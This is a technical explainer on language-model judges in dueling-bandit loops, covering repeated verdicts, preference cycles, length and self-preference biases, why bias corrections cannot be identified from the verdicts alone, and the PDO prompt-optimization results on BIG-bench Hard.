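Repeating a question can do harm if the learner counts each answer as independent evidence. After one win for A over B, the Beta distribution in Double Thompson Sampling gives B a one-in-four chance of being the better arm. After twenty copies of the same verdict, that chance falls to about one in two million, although the copies add no new evidence.

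When the arms are prompts, the remedy is to run each duel on a fresh input. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of verdicts across many inputs, and two runs on the same input disagree 5 per cent of the time. A single verdict has a variance of 0.24, of which the judge's randomness contributes only 0.025 and differences between inputs contribute the rest. For the same number of calls, asking the judge ten times about each input shrinks the margin of error by about 5 per cent, while using ten times as many inputs shrinks it by 68 per cent.

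Ayyagari's results agree with this calculation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the sets of the top one, three and five models were identical in all ten runs. The order within about half of the pairs of neighbouring models was still statistically uncertain, mainly because the benchmarks contain a limited number of requests. The Sonnet judges were noisier, and their top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

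When the arms are individual answers, there are no new inputs to sample. If the model reports probabilities for its possible replies, one call shows how close the decision was, so repeating it adds little. Changing the wording or the judge is more informative. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, such as a newer version beating an older one. Twelve held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them.

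### Learners tested on stored verdicts

To avoid repeated model calls, researchers often collect each verdict once and replay it when testing different learners. Xu and colleagues show that replaying verdicts can change which learner looks best. They designed a rule that finds the five best of 30 answers by choosing comparisons that involve answers whose place in the top five is uncertain.

With stored verdicts from Llama-3.1-8B, the rule found 81 per cent of the best answers after 120 comparisons, against 72 per cent for Thompson sampling and 67 per cent for LUCB, a standard method that compares the weakest answer in the current top five with the strongest one outside it.

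They then drew a new verdict at every query from the judge's probabilities, which lay between 0.2 and 0.8 for 43 per cent of pairs. The rule still had the highest average, but they could not distinguish it statistically from Thompson sampling or LUCB at any of the four budgets. It still beat a plain round robin at three of the four.

Xu and colleagues warn that, when verdicts vary, a rule like theirs can keep returning to the same pair until the estimates are updated, because it always selects the pair with the highest priority. Thompson sampling spreads its queries because its draws are random. A developer whose judge runs at temperature one should therefore test a learner on fresh verdicts, or at least on simulated ones.

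### Circular verdicts and circular preferences

Pokharel and colleagues measure agreement with a single ranking by counting circular triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If every pair of n arms has one verdict and arm i wins sᵢ of its duels, a formula from Kendall and Smith gives

number of circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

In a cycle of three arms, each arm wins once, so the number is 1 − 0 = 1. Both judges in the earlier five-arm example produced win counts of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives 10 − (6 + 3 + 1) = 0. Each judge's verdicts fit a ranking perfectly, but Judge 2 picks the wrong winner. Pokharel and colleagues warn that their measure cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

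Circular verdicts don't necessarily mean circular preferences either. The preferences in the original three-prompt example have a clear order, but collecting one verdict per pair will produce a cycle 18 per cent of the time. A judge that tossed coins would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are common whenever the alternatives are almost equal.

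Ties account for many of the reported violations. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. This need not be a mistake, because two differences can each be too small to notice but add up to a noticeable one. Llama-3.1-70B violated the paper's rules in 15.2 per cent of the groups of answers tested, mostly through ties.

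The standard procedure shows the judge each pair in both orders and records contradictory verdicts as a tie. In tests, adding the judge's probabilities from the two orders and choosing the likeliest outcome instead reduced violations to 4.4 per cent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites another study in which ties caused 85 to 90 per cent of violations. A learner that forces the judge to name a winner gets no ties, so the frequency of these violations is weak evidence of how often cycles occur in a dueling bandit.

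Random sampling probably does not explain all the inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models on an easy and a hard set of answers, and found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed the models' scores for instability within pairs or for violations of a single ranking. Both scores were about two and a half to three times as high on the hard set as on the easy one. The larger model was slightly less consistent than the smaller one.

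Language-model judges also differ from the simulated judges that researchers often use. When Pokharel and colleagues simulated verdicts with a Bradley-Terry model, adding candidates made the verdicts fit a single ranking better. With real language models, the fit levelled off, though the final rankings kept getting more stable between runs.

### Twenty chatbots and a changing baseline

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of cycles in language-model judges. It used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to one baseline model's. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both at temperature zero, judged answers from 20 chatbots. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities.

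The first analysis covered four sets of three chatbots. When probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as ties, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, most often when all three chatbots were about equally good. Without ties, the range was 0.25 to 2.9 per cent.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions with ties and on at most 2 per cent without them. Its position bias was much stronger, so many of its preferences were close to one half after averaging over the two answer orders. The researchers suggest that its other biases then ranked the answers consistently. A low number of cycles therefore does not show that a judge recognises quality.

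Most cycles occurred where the order of the answers affected the verdict. For the three most evenly matched chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 68 instructions, and it preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on only one of these. Asking it to reason before choosing made it less sensitive to order, but it was then inconsistent on 153 instructions. Giving it a checklist of criteria reduced the number only from 68 to 64.

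GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all instructions, contained no cycle among any three of the 20 chatbots. When the researchers used a single verdict for each instruction, with the two responses in random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. These results are reassuring for a loop that compares models or prompts over many inputs.

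Rankings can depend on the baseline even when no cycle exists. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the chatbots being compared, won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but the observed rate was 72 per cent.

Xu and colleagues ranked the chatbots 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20 per cent of the chatbots held the same position in all the rankings, and an average of 61 per cent held the same position in any two rankings. Some of these shifts would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge, because 805 instructions are too few to reliably separate chatbots that are almost equal.

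They then had every chatbot compete against every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The reported correlations imply the following numbers of chatbot pairs in the wrong order, out of 190.

| Method | Without correction for length | With correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
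| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin helped, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more. A full round robin of 20 chatbots needs 190 matches instead of 19. A version with fewer matches adds one chatbot at a time and matches it against opponents with similar estimated scores. With 20 chatbots already ranked, a new one needs about five matches, and the rankings were almost as good as those from the full round robin.

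A dueling-bandit learner also avoids a fixed baseline if it varies both arms. It doesn't fully avoid one if it tests every challenger against the current leader, because its estimates for the challengers then all depend on comparisons with that leader.

### Choosing a winner from a cycle

Now suppose that users' preferences really are circular, and that they prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7 and C to A with probability 0.6. The learner needs about 420 duels to establish this with margins of error no larger than each probability's distance from 0.5. As in the earlier cycle, there is no Condorcet winner and all three prompts tie on Copeland score.

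A Bradley-Terry model still returns scores when preferences are circular. If each pair has the same number of duels, the best fit gives B about 0.13, A zero and C about −0.13. The model then predicts that B beats A and A beats C, each with probability 0.53, so it picks the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. More duels make the scores more precise but don't correct these predictions.

The scores also depend on which duels the learner chooses. If it compares A with B ten times as often as it compares the other pairs, A ranks first in the fit. An adaptive learner can therefore influence the winner through its choice of questions, even if the users' preferences never change.

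| Rule | Choice | What the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland winner | Tie between A, B and C | It needs another reason to choose |
| Highest average win rate | B, with 0.55 | 60 per cent of users would prefer A |
| Bradley-Terry, equal duels | B | The scores misstate two of three preferences |
| Von Neumann lottery | A half the time, B and C a quarter each | Different users get different prompts |

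An option's average win rate depends on which rivals it is compared with. If the company adds two exact copies of A, B's average falls to 0.475 and C becomes the winner with 0.525. Choosing by average win rate therefore makes sense only if the rivals represent alternatives that users will encounter.

The von Neumann lottery, which no single prompt beats on average, does not depend on copies in this way, because copies of A split A's half of the probability. But using it means the company has to maintain three prompts, and a user may get noticeably different answers from one day to the next. A company that can accept only one prompt needs a different rule.

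Before choosing a rule, the company should find out why the cycle exists. Suppose a third of users rank the prompts A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The same can happen when a judge is consistent within each type of request but ranks the prompts differently from one type to another. In both cases the company would do better to choose a prompt for each group of users or type of request.

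The judge's matrix may also contain a cycle that users' preferences don't. Users could all prefer A, for example, so the company needs human verdicts on the three pairs. If the cycle involves only weak arms and another arm beats them all, the company can ignore it.

### Comparing answers or scoring them

A judge can also score each answer separately, and the learner can compare the scores. Scoring K answers takes K calls, while comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2. Separate scoring also avoids putting one answer before the other in a prompt, and fixed scores can't form a cycle.

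The usual argument for direct comparison is that models, like people, are better at choosing between two answers than at rating one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites research in which comparisons were more stable than scores and closer to human judgements. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored between 0 and 1, with GPT-5's scores as the standard. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61 per cent of the answers. Its scores correlated at only 0.39 with GPT-5's, but when it scored two answers differently, GPT-5's scores put them in the same order 73.6 per cent of the time. Sood concludes that models are more useful for comparing answers than for measuring their quality.

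These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Sood derived the comparisons from the scores, so the analysis doesn't test whether asking the judge for a direct comparison works better. The 73.6 per cent agreement also excludes ties, and it falls to 64 per cent if each tie counts as half correct. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.39 would agree on the order of about 63 per cent of pairs, so the comparisons add little information to the correlation. GPT-5 may also differ from human users. Sood acknowledges contrary evidence, including a study by Jeong and others in which direct comparison amplified some of the judges' biases.

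Scores and comparisons from the same judge can also conflict. Wang and colleagues found conflicts on 23.3 per cent of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them directly. They counted reversals, equal scores with a preference in the comparison, and different scores with a tie. When they had the judge use a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, conflicts fell to 14.9 per cent, so some of the original conflicts came from rounding. The remaining conflicts don't show which format is closer to what people prefer.

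Yagubyan's two judges gave average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 to the two groups of answers. Within a pair, the scores differed by only 0.19 points on average for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet on a typical pair, each judge chose the same winner about 95 per cent of the time. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate tiny differences. Scores so close to the maximum may also hide real differences.

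The exaggeration can help a learner that only has to find a winner, because a consistent preference takes fewer duels to detect. But it is a problem for a company that wants to know how much better the winner is. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 0.95 means a score difference of 2.9, even if users would hardly notice the improvement. The company should not use the judge's win rate alone to decide whether the improvement justifies replacing a prompt.

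Scores can still help remove clearly bad arms before the duels begin. Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1-nano gave both answers the same score in 23 pairs and scored the better answer higher in 22 of the other 26. Eighteen of those 26 pairs involved a model set up to be unhelpful, and GPT-4.1-nano scored the better answer higher in all 18. It did so in only four of the remaining eight.

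## Preference for length, style and the judge's own writing

Presentation bias is a judge's preference for length, formatting or style, independent of quality. Swapping the order of the two answers does not remove it, so it is a systematic error that favours the same arms in every duel.

### Length and elaboration

Whether judges favor a longer answer depends on the kind of text that was added. Xu and colleagues, who also measured β for fifteen judges, showed GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same factual content. It always chose the elaborate version, whose extra clauses only sounded authoritative, and it always chose the version with markdown formatting. Obvious filler, however, counted against an answer.

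*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that models differ in their preference for length. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, three judges, including Llama, preferred the longer one, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. When the shorter answer was cut off and the longer one was complete, every judge chose the complete one in at least 88 per cent of cases.

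*Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for length in 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and chance alone could produce a larger correlation with 2,391 pairs. The paper concludes that the preference has become much weaker since 2023, but limits this conclusion to the one prompt it tested.

A near-zero correlation between answer length and a judge's preferences doesn't rule out a bias toward length. If the longer answers in a collection are slightly worse on average, an unbiased judge should show a negative correlation, and a bias toward length could raise it to zero. The judge with the largest correlation, 0.010, was GPT-4o-mini, which always chose the elaborate version in the other test. Comparing answers that differ only in elaboration would be a better way to test for this preference.

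### English answers and the judge's own answers

The language an answer is written in can also influence a verdict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. Most judges were more accurate when the correct answer was in English, which means they chose English answers too often.

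The judges differed more when the question was not in English. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured answers in the language of the question. These preferences might arise because models prefer text they find predictable. But predictability correlated only weakly with the verdicts, and a preference for English remained even when the answers were equally predictable.

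A model may also favour its own answers, which matters when the same model is both judge and arm. This self-preference is hard to measure because a good model's answers may be better than the others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it. By this measure, a model shows self-preference only if it ranks its own answers higher than the other models do, however good those answers are.

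*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compared ten models' ratings of themselves with the ratings they received from the other models, using 500 requests from Arena-Hard. GPT-4o rated itself 38 per cent lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90 per cent higher. On a second set of 100 requests, the differences ranged from 21 per cent lower to 56 per cent higher.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They showed each pair in both orders to the model that had written one of the answers, and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer both times when it had written neither.

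The difference ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, is not really neutral. It almost never gave the same verdict in both answer orders, so it had little opportunity to favour any model consistently.

Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove any general preference for a style, but it probably doesn't, because either answer in a pair can be the designated one. A preference for elaborate answers then raises the rate for some designated answers and lowers it for others, and the baseline mainly reflects the judge's consistency. A model that prefers elaborate answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own answers.

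Recognition also seems to contribute to self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges checked answers against lists of criteria and guessed which answers were their own. Self-preference was clearly stronger for answers they recognised. Among the answers each judge found most predictable, the self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) was 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions.

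A developer can avoid self-preference by using a judge that wrote none of the arms, although Yang and colleagues cite evidence that judges can also favour related models. They asked judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average among models with a strong bias.

### Why duels cannot separate quality from presentation

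The natural correction is to add the suspect feature to the Bradley-Terry model. Let x(i) be 1 if arm i is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. When arm i comes first and arm j second,

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j) + c(x(i) − x(j)) + β))

A positive c means that the judge favours elaborate answers. The feature could also be word count, or whether the judge wrote the answer. A developer would fit s, c and β to the verdicts and then rank the arms by s alone.

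Xu and colleagues prove that the verdicts cannot determine c. Choose any number m, raise the quality of every arm by m times its feature, and lower c by m. The part of the exponent that depends on the arms becomes

[s(i) + m·x(i)] − [s(j) + m·x(j)] + (c − m)(x(i) − x(j))

= s(i) − s(j) + m(x(i) − x(j)) + (c − m)(x(i) − x(j))

= s(i) − s(j) + c(x(i) − x(j))

The sum s(i) + c·x(i) is the same as before the change, so every win probability stays the same, whichever pairs the learner compares and however often. For each arm, the verdicts determine only this sum, the arm's apparent quality, up to a constant shared by all arms. They also determine β if the presentation order varies, unlike x, which is fixed for each arm.

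In the running example, users prefer prompt A to prompt B with probability 0.6, which gives A a score lead of 0.41. Suppose that B produces elaborate answers, A and C produce plain ones, and the judge agrees with users about quality but has a c of 1. The judge then prefers B to A with probability 0.64. The judge's verdicts fit each row of this table equally well.

| A's lead over B in quality | c | Chance that B beats A |
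|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| −0.59 | 0 | 0.64 |

A is better in the first row, the two prompts are equal in the second, and B is better in the third. Duels with C don't help tell these cases apart, because C's answers are plain like A's, so raising B's quality and lowering c by the same amount also leaves B's chance of beating C unchanged.

The proof assumes that each arm has its own unconstrained score and a single fixed value of the feature. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that psychometricians, who measure ability with tests, have long known about the same problem. They object that people who correct language-model judges often report c as if they had measured it.

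Adding more judges only partly separates their biases from differences in quality. If two judges agree about quality, comparing their verdicts shows how much more one favors elaboration than the other, but any preference for elaboration that they share still looks like a difference in quality. A model's preference for its own writing is easier to detect because other judges may not share it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to move ten judges' ratings towards their consensus, and they warn that this may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. When the network was given the similarity of each answer to the judge's own writing, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Without this input, the judges agreed with each other even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51.

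### Win counts and the wrong winner

A learner that only counts wins ranks the arms by apparent quality. In the example, it needs about 90 duels to establish that the judge prefers B, fewer than the 185 it would need with an unbiased judge to establish that A is better. Further duels only increase its confidence in B.

The same thing happens when the learner seeks several good arms instead of one winner. An elaborate arm ranks above a better plain arm whenever the difference in quality is smaller than c. If the plain arm belongs in the top five and the elaborate one does not, the win counts can converge on the wrong five.

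The size of c also limits the damage. An arm can't win through elaboration alone if it is more than c worse than its rival. If users' choices follow the same quality scores, their regret per round is therefore at most

1 / (1 + e^−c) − 1/2

That is 0.11 when c is 0.46 and 0.36 when c is 1.78. A judge with a mild preference for elaborate answers can still eliminate clearly bad arms.

Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, give evidence for this more favourable view. They used five judges to rank between 10 and 27 models on five benchmarks with known answers. On four of them, the judges' rankings differed from the accuracy rankings on only 6 to 9 per cent of model pairs. Correcting for style and self-preference barely changed the rankings.

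Superficial features influenced the judges in the 60 per cent of comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong. Repetitive text lowered an answer's chance of winning these comparisons from 0.81 to 0.29, but had no such effect when only one answer was correct. The judges' choices between two right or two wrong answers still ranked the models fairly accurately, so the features they relied on had some connection with accuracy.

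A dueling-bandit learner may do worse than these rankings suggest. It soon stops testing bad arms and spends most of its duels on close rivals, which are more likely to be both right or both wrong. Presentation then has more influence on the verdicts while the learner is choosing its winner.

### Thirty answers and fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues measured the harm on the sets of 30 Moon answers from their test of position bias. About half of the answers in each set were elaborate, and they made sure that elaboration was almost uncorrelated with quality.

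The table gives the share of the five fully correct answers in each set that ranked in the top five, with and without the correction for elaboration and position.

| Judge | c | Without correction | With correction | Sets of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.45 | 64% | 86% | 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | +1.32 | 60% | 87% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 80% | 100% | 5 |
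| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | +0.63 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.44 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.38 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Phi-4 | +0.34 | 86% | 92% | 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | +0.22 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% | 3 |
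| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 12% | 8% | 5 |

The correction raised the share of correct answers in the top five by 20 to 32 percentage points for the five cheap judges. With Llama-3.1-8B, the top five contained an average of 2.5 correct answers before the correction and 4.1 after it. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant on their own, because the other three judges had too few sets for a gain of any size to reach significance. Llama's result also held up on answers about Python and algorithms, where the share rose from 46 to 72 per cent.

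Seven judges, most of them frontier models, found all five correct answers without the correction, so it could not improve their results. The evidence for their accuracy is limited, because each was tested on only one to three sets and the judges shared the same sets. A judge can also get a perfect result and still prefer elaboration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a c of 0.46, but the false statements evidently outweighed it. If c were the same when it compared prompts A and B, whose scores differ by 0.41, it would choose the wrong one.

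The correction lowered the share of top answers found from 86 to 79 per cent when a simulated judge had no bias. It was also no more accurate than a simpler method that removes the part of each arm's rating predicted by its length. For the five cheap judges, both methods found 85 per cent of the correct answers on average.

Correcting a cheap judge can still save money. With about 200 well-chosen comparisons, the corrected GPT-4o-mini found 89 per cent of the best answers for 1.4 cents at July 2026 prices. GPT-5.1 found 93 per cent for 28 cents and all of them for 42 cents. GPT-4o-mini did worse with all 870 comparisons, finding 76 per cent, and Xu and colleagues have no definite explanation for this.

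### What the correction assumes

The correction worked even though the verdicts contain no information about c. The fitting procedure assumes in advance that the quality scores and c are all probably close to zero, and this assumption selects one of the many combinations that fit the verdicts equally well. In these sets, the selected c is almost exactly the average apparent quality of the elaborate answers minus that of the plain ones.

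The correction therefore treats any average advantage of elaborate answers as bias. That was right for the Moon answers, because the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality. If elaborate answers were instead better by 0.6 on average and the judge overrated them by 1, the correction would subtract about 1.6 and leave them underrated by 0.6.

Xu and colleagues varied the correlation between quality and elaboration in a simulation. The correction helped steadily less as the correlation rose, and began to do harm at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the size of the judge's bias and the number of arms. Developers can't use these values as a threshold, because they vary with the task and measuring the correlation requires knowing the true quality.

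Tests on existing data had mixed results, as we would expect from this. LLMBar contains answer pairs with human labels, and in some parts the worse answer was written to look attractive. SummEval contains the news summaries described earlier, with human quality scores. Nectar has seven answers to each request, which GPT-4 ranked.

| Data | Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
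| LLMBar, Neighbor | Agreement with human label | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Manual | Agreement with human label | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, Natural | Agreement with human label | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Top two answers found | 58% | 52% |

The correction helped most on the Neighbor pairs. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40 per cent of them, but the longer answer was better in only 13 per cent. On the Natural pairs, it chose the longer answer in 55 per cent and the longer answer was better in 56 per cent, so there was little length bias to correct. Adjusting for length and formatting can bring the judge's choices closer to human ones, but the adjustment was learned from human labels, which a developer may not have.

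On SummEval and Nectar, the correction used no labels and made the results worse. Longer summaries in SummEval had higher human scores, so subtracting the advantage of length also removed some of the credit they deserved for quality. That result covers only 20 articles. Nectar is weaker evidence about human preferences because its standard is a ranking by GPT-4, which favors detail. If the judge and the standard both favor length, correcting only the judge lowers their agreement, whether or not people prefer longer answers.

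By contrast, in the study of twenty chatbots described earlier, correcting for length roughly halved the number of chatbot pairs ranked in the opposite order from human votes. Whether to correct for length therefore depends on the task, and a developer needs evidence beyond the judge's verdicts to decide.

### Showing the same content in two versions

If the learner controls how answers are presented, it can get that evidence by running a duel between a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. The two versions have the same quality score, so the scores cancel. Averaging the elaborate version's log-odds of winning across both presentation orders removes β and leaves c.

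Suppose an elaborate version of A's answers beats the plain version 73 per cent of the time, so c is 1. B's apparent lead over A was 0.59. Subtracting 1 leaves A ahead by 0.41, which matches the users' preference. By a normal approximation, establishing A's lead takes about 220 duels between the two versions of A and another 220 between A and B. An unbiased judge would need about 100 duels in total. If c is the same for all arms, the learner has to estimate it only once.

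Xu and colleagues call this a paired rendering design and tested it with four open models. They wrote between 8 and 40 answers per set, each in two versions. One analysis of the verdicts gave each version its own quality score, and the other gave both versions the same score. The table shows how much the best fit changed when the researchers moved c by up to 1 in either direction and refitted all the scores.

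| Answers, each in two versions | Comparisons per set | Separate scores | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0 | 172.7 |

The unit is the nat, a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm of the likelihood. A change of 10.8 means the best value of c makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value tried. With separate scores, the change was zero in all 48 sets, even though the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. The proof guarantees this result, so the experiment is more an illustration than a test. Both analyses used the same verdicts, so the difference between them comes from knowing which versions share a score.

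Other features can be varied in the same way. For example, Zhou and colleagues used translated answers, with the correct answer in English in one comparison and in the other language in another. Self-preference would be harder to vary, since a rewritten answer may no longer count as the judge's own.

The method assumes that the elaborate version is no better than the plain one. Users may disagree, since headings can make an answer easier to read, and the duels between versions precisely measure only the judge's preference. If users prefer the elaborate version of A 60 per cent of the time, they share 0.41 of the judge's c of 1, and only the remaining 0.59 is bias. Subtracting the full 1 would then penalise elaborate prompts for something users like.

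### Switching the correction on only if labels support it

Xu and colleagues therefore propose a trusted-label gate. The developer obtains reliable verdicts on a small number of pairs, ranks the arms with and without the correction, and keeps the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one. The developer can thus test whether the correction helps on the task without determining c.

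They tested the gate with five judges on 60 sets of answers, drawing the trusted labels 100 times for each set. The table covers the sets where elaboration was unrelated to quality, so the gate should have allowed the correction.

| Trusted labels | Correction allowed | Best answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 74% |

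Always applying the correction to these sets would have found 85 per cent of the best answers, so even with 40 labels the gate misses much of the possible gain. It is more reliable at blocking the correction where it would do harm. On sets where more elaborate answers tended to be better, it wrongly allowed the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions with five labels, and never with ten or more. Because these decisions come from only 60 sets, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent of sets.

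The trusted labels can come from people or from a stronger model. A stronger model is cheaper than people, but it may share the weaker judge's preference for elaboration, in which case the gate would reject a correction that users need. If the aim is to serve users, at least some of the labels should come from them.

Forty labels from a strong model cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons on one set. If the same decision applies to 100 sets, the labels add about a tenth to the cost of the comparisons. The developer has to repeat the check when the type of request changes, because length may be padding in one kind of answer and useful detail in another. Repeating it also makes sense if someone has rewritten the candidates to win more of the judge's comparisons.

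## Loops that have been run with a language model as judge

Measured biases and agreement rates only suggest how well a judge will do in a loop. Several research groups have run such loops, with a learner choosing the duels and a language model judging them. In some cases they could check the winner against correct answers.

### Finding a prompt without correct answers

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* introduces PDO, a system that searches for a good prompt when a developer has typical inputs but no correct answers for them. The arms are prompts, and in each duel a language model answers the same input with two of them. The judge reads the two outputs in random order and picks the better one. In the main experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts, answered the inputs and judged the duels.

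A run on a reasoning task has four steps:

1. The model summarises some unlabelled examples and writes 20 prompts, using randomly chosen writing tips to make them varied.
2. In each of 30 rounds, Double Thompson Sampling chooses which prompts to compare, and the judge gives 25 verdicts. PDO keeps a separate Beta distribution for each pair of prompts.
3. After rounds 10 and 20, PDO ranks the prompts by how many rivals each one beats. The model writes ten new prompts by editing the top three, for example by changing the tone or adding invented worked examples. The new prompts replace the ten lowest-ranked ones.
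4. At the end, PDO returns the prompt that beats the most rivals, its estimate of the Copeland winner. If several prompts tie, it takes the one with the highest average win rate.

PDO never has a prompt duel itself, because it only needs a good prompt at the end and can use every round to ask.

The judge gives 750 verdicts in a run, about four for each of the 190 pairs among the first 20 prompts. In the earlier three-prompt example, establishing a gap of 0.1 for a single pair took 185 verdicts. PDO therefore can't identify the Copeland winner with much confidence. Wu and Liu's regret guarantee doesn't help at this scale either, because for 20 arms and 750 duels K² log T is about 2,600, more than the largest possible regret. The run can still end with a good prompt, since a developer loses little if PDO returns the second best.

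On multiple-choice tasks, the judge is told to decide which answer is correct if the two prompts led to different answers, and which reasoning is better if they led to the same one. The researchers treat sound reasoning as evidence that the answer wasn't a lucky guess. On open questions, the judge compares the answers on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity.

### Sixteen reasoning tasks

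The researchers tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems for language models. They used half of each dataset for the search and half for testing, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared PDO with no added prompt, two standard prompts (one asks the model to reason step by step, the other to plan first) and SPO, a method that repeatedly revises one prompt and keeps the revision if a judge prefers its outputs.

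PDO had the highest accuracy on 13 tasks. The table shows two of its largest gains and the three tasks where another method scored higher. The last column gives the accuracy when the researchers chose from the same candidates using correct answers instead of the judge.

| Task | No added prompt | Best alternative | PDO, judge's choice | PDO, choice by correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 76.6% | 86.1% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
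| Tracking-7 (seven objects changing places) | 49.9% | 54.3% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Geometric (naming a shape from drawing code) | 43.4% | 65.0% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Logical-7 (putting seven objects in order) | 73.9% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Salient (finding translation errors) | 69.8% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 69.5% |

The losses have different causes. On the geometry task, the candidates included a much better prompt, and the judge's choice cost 11 percentage points. On Logical-7 and Salient, even the prompt chosen with correct answers did slightly worse than no added prompt. A better judge of the final candidates would have gained little there, because the search hadn't produced a good prompt. (The judge might still share the blame, since it influenced which prompts the model rewrote.)

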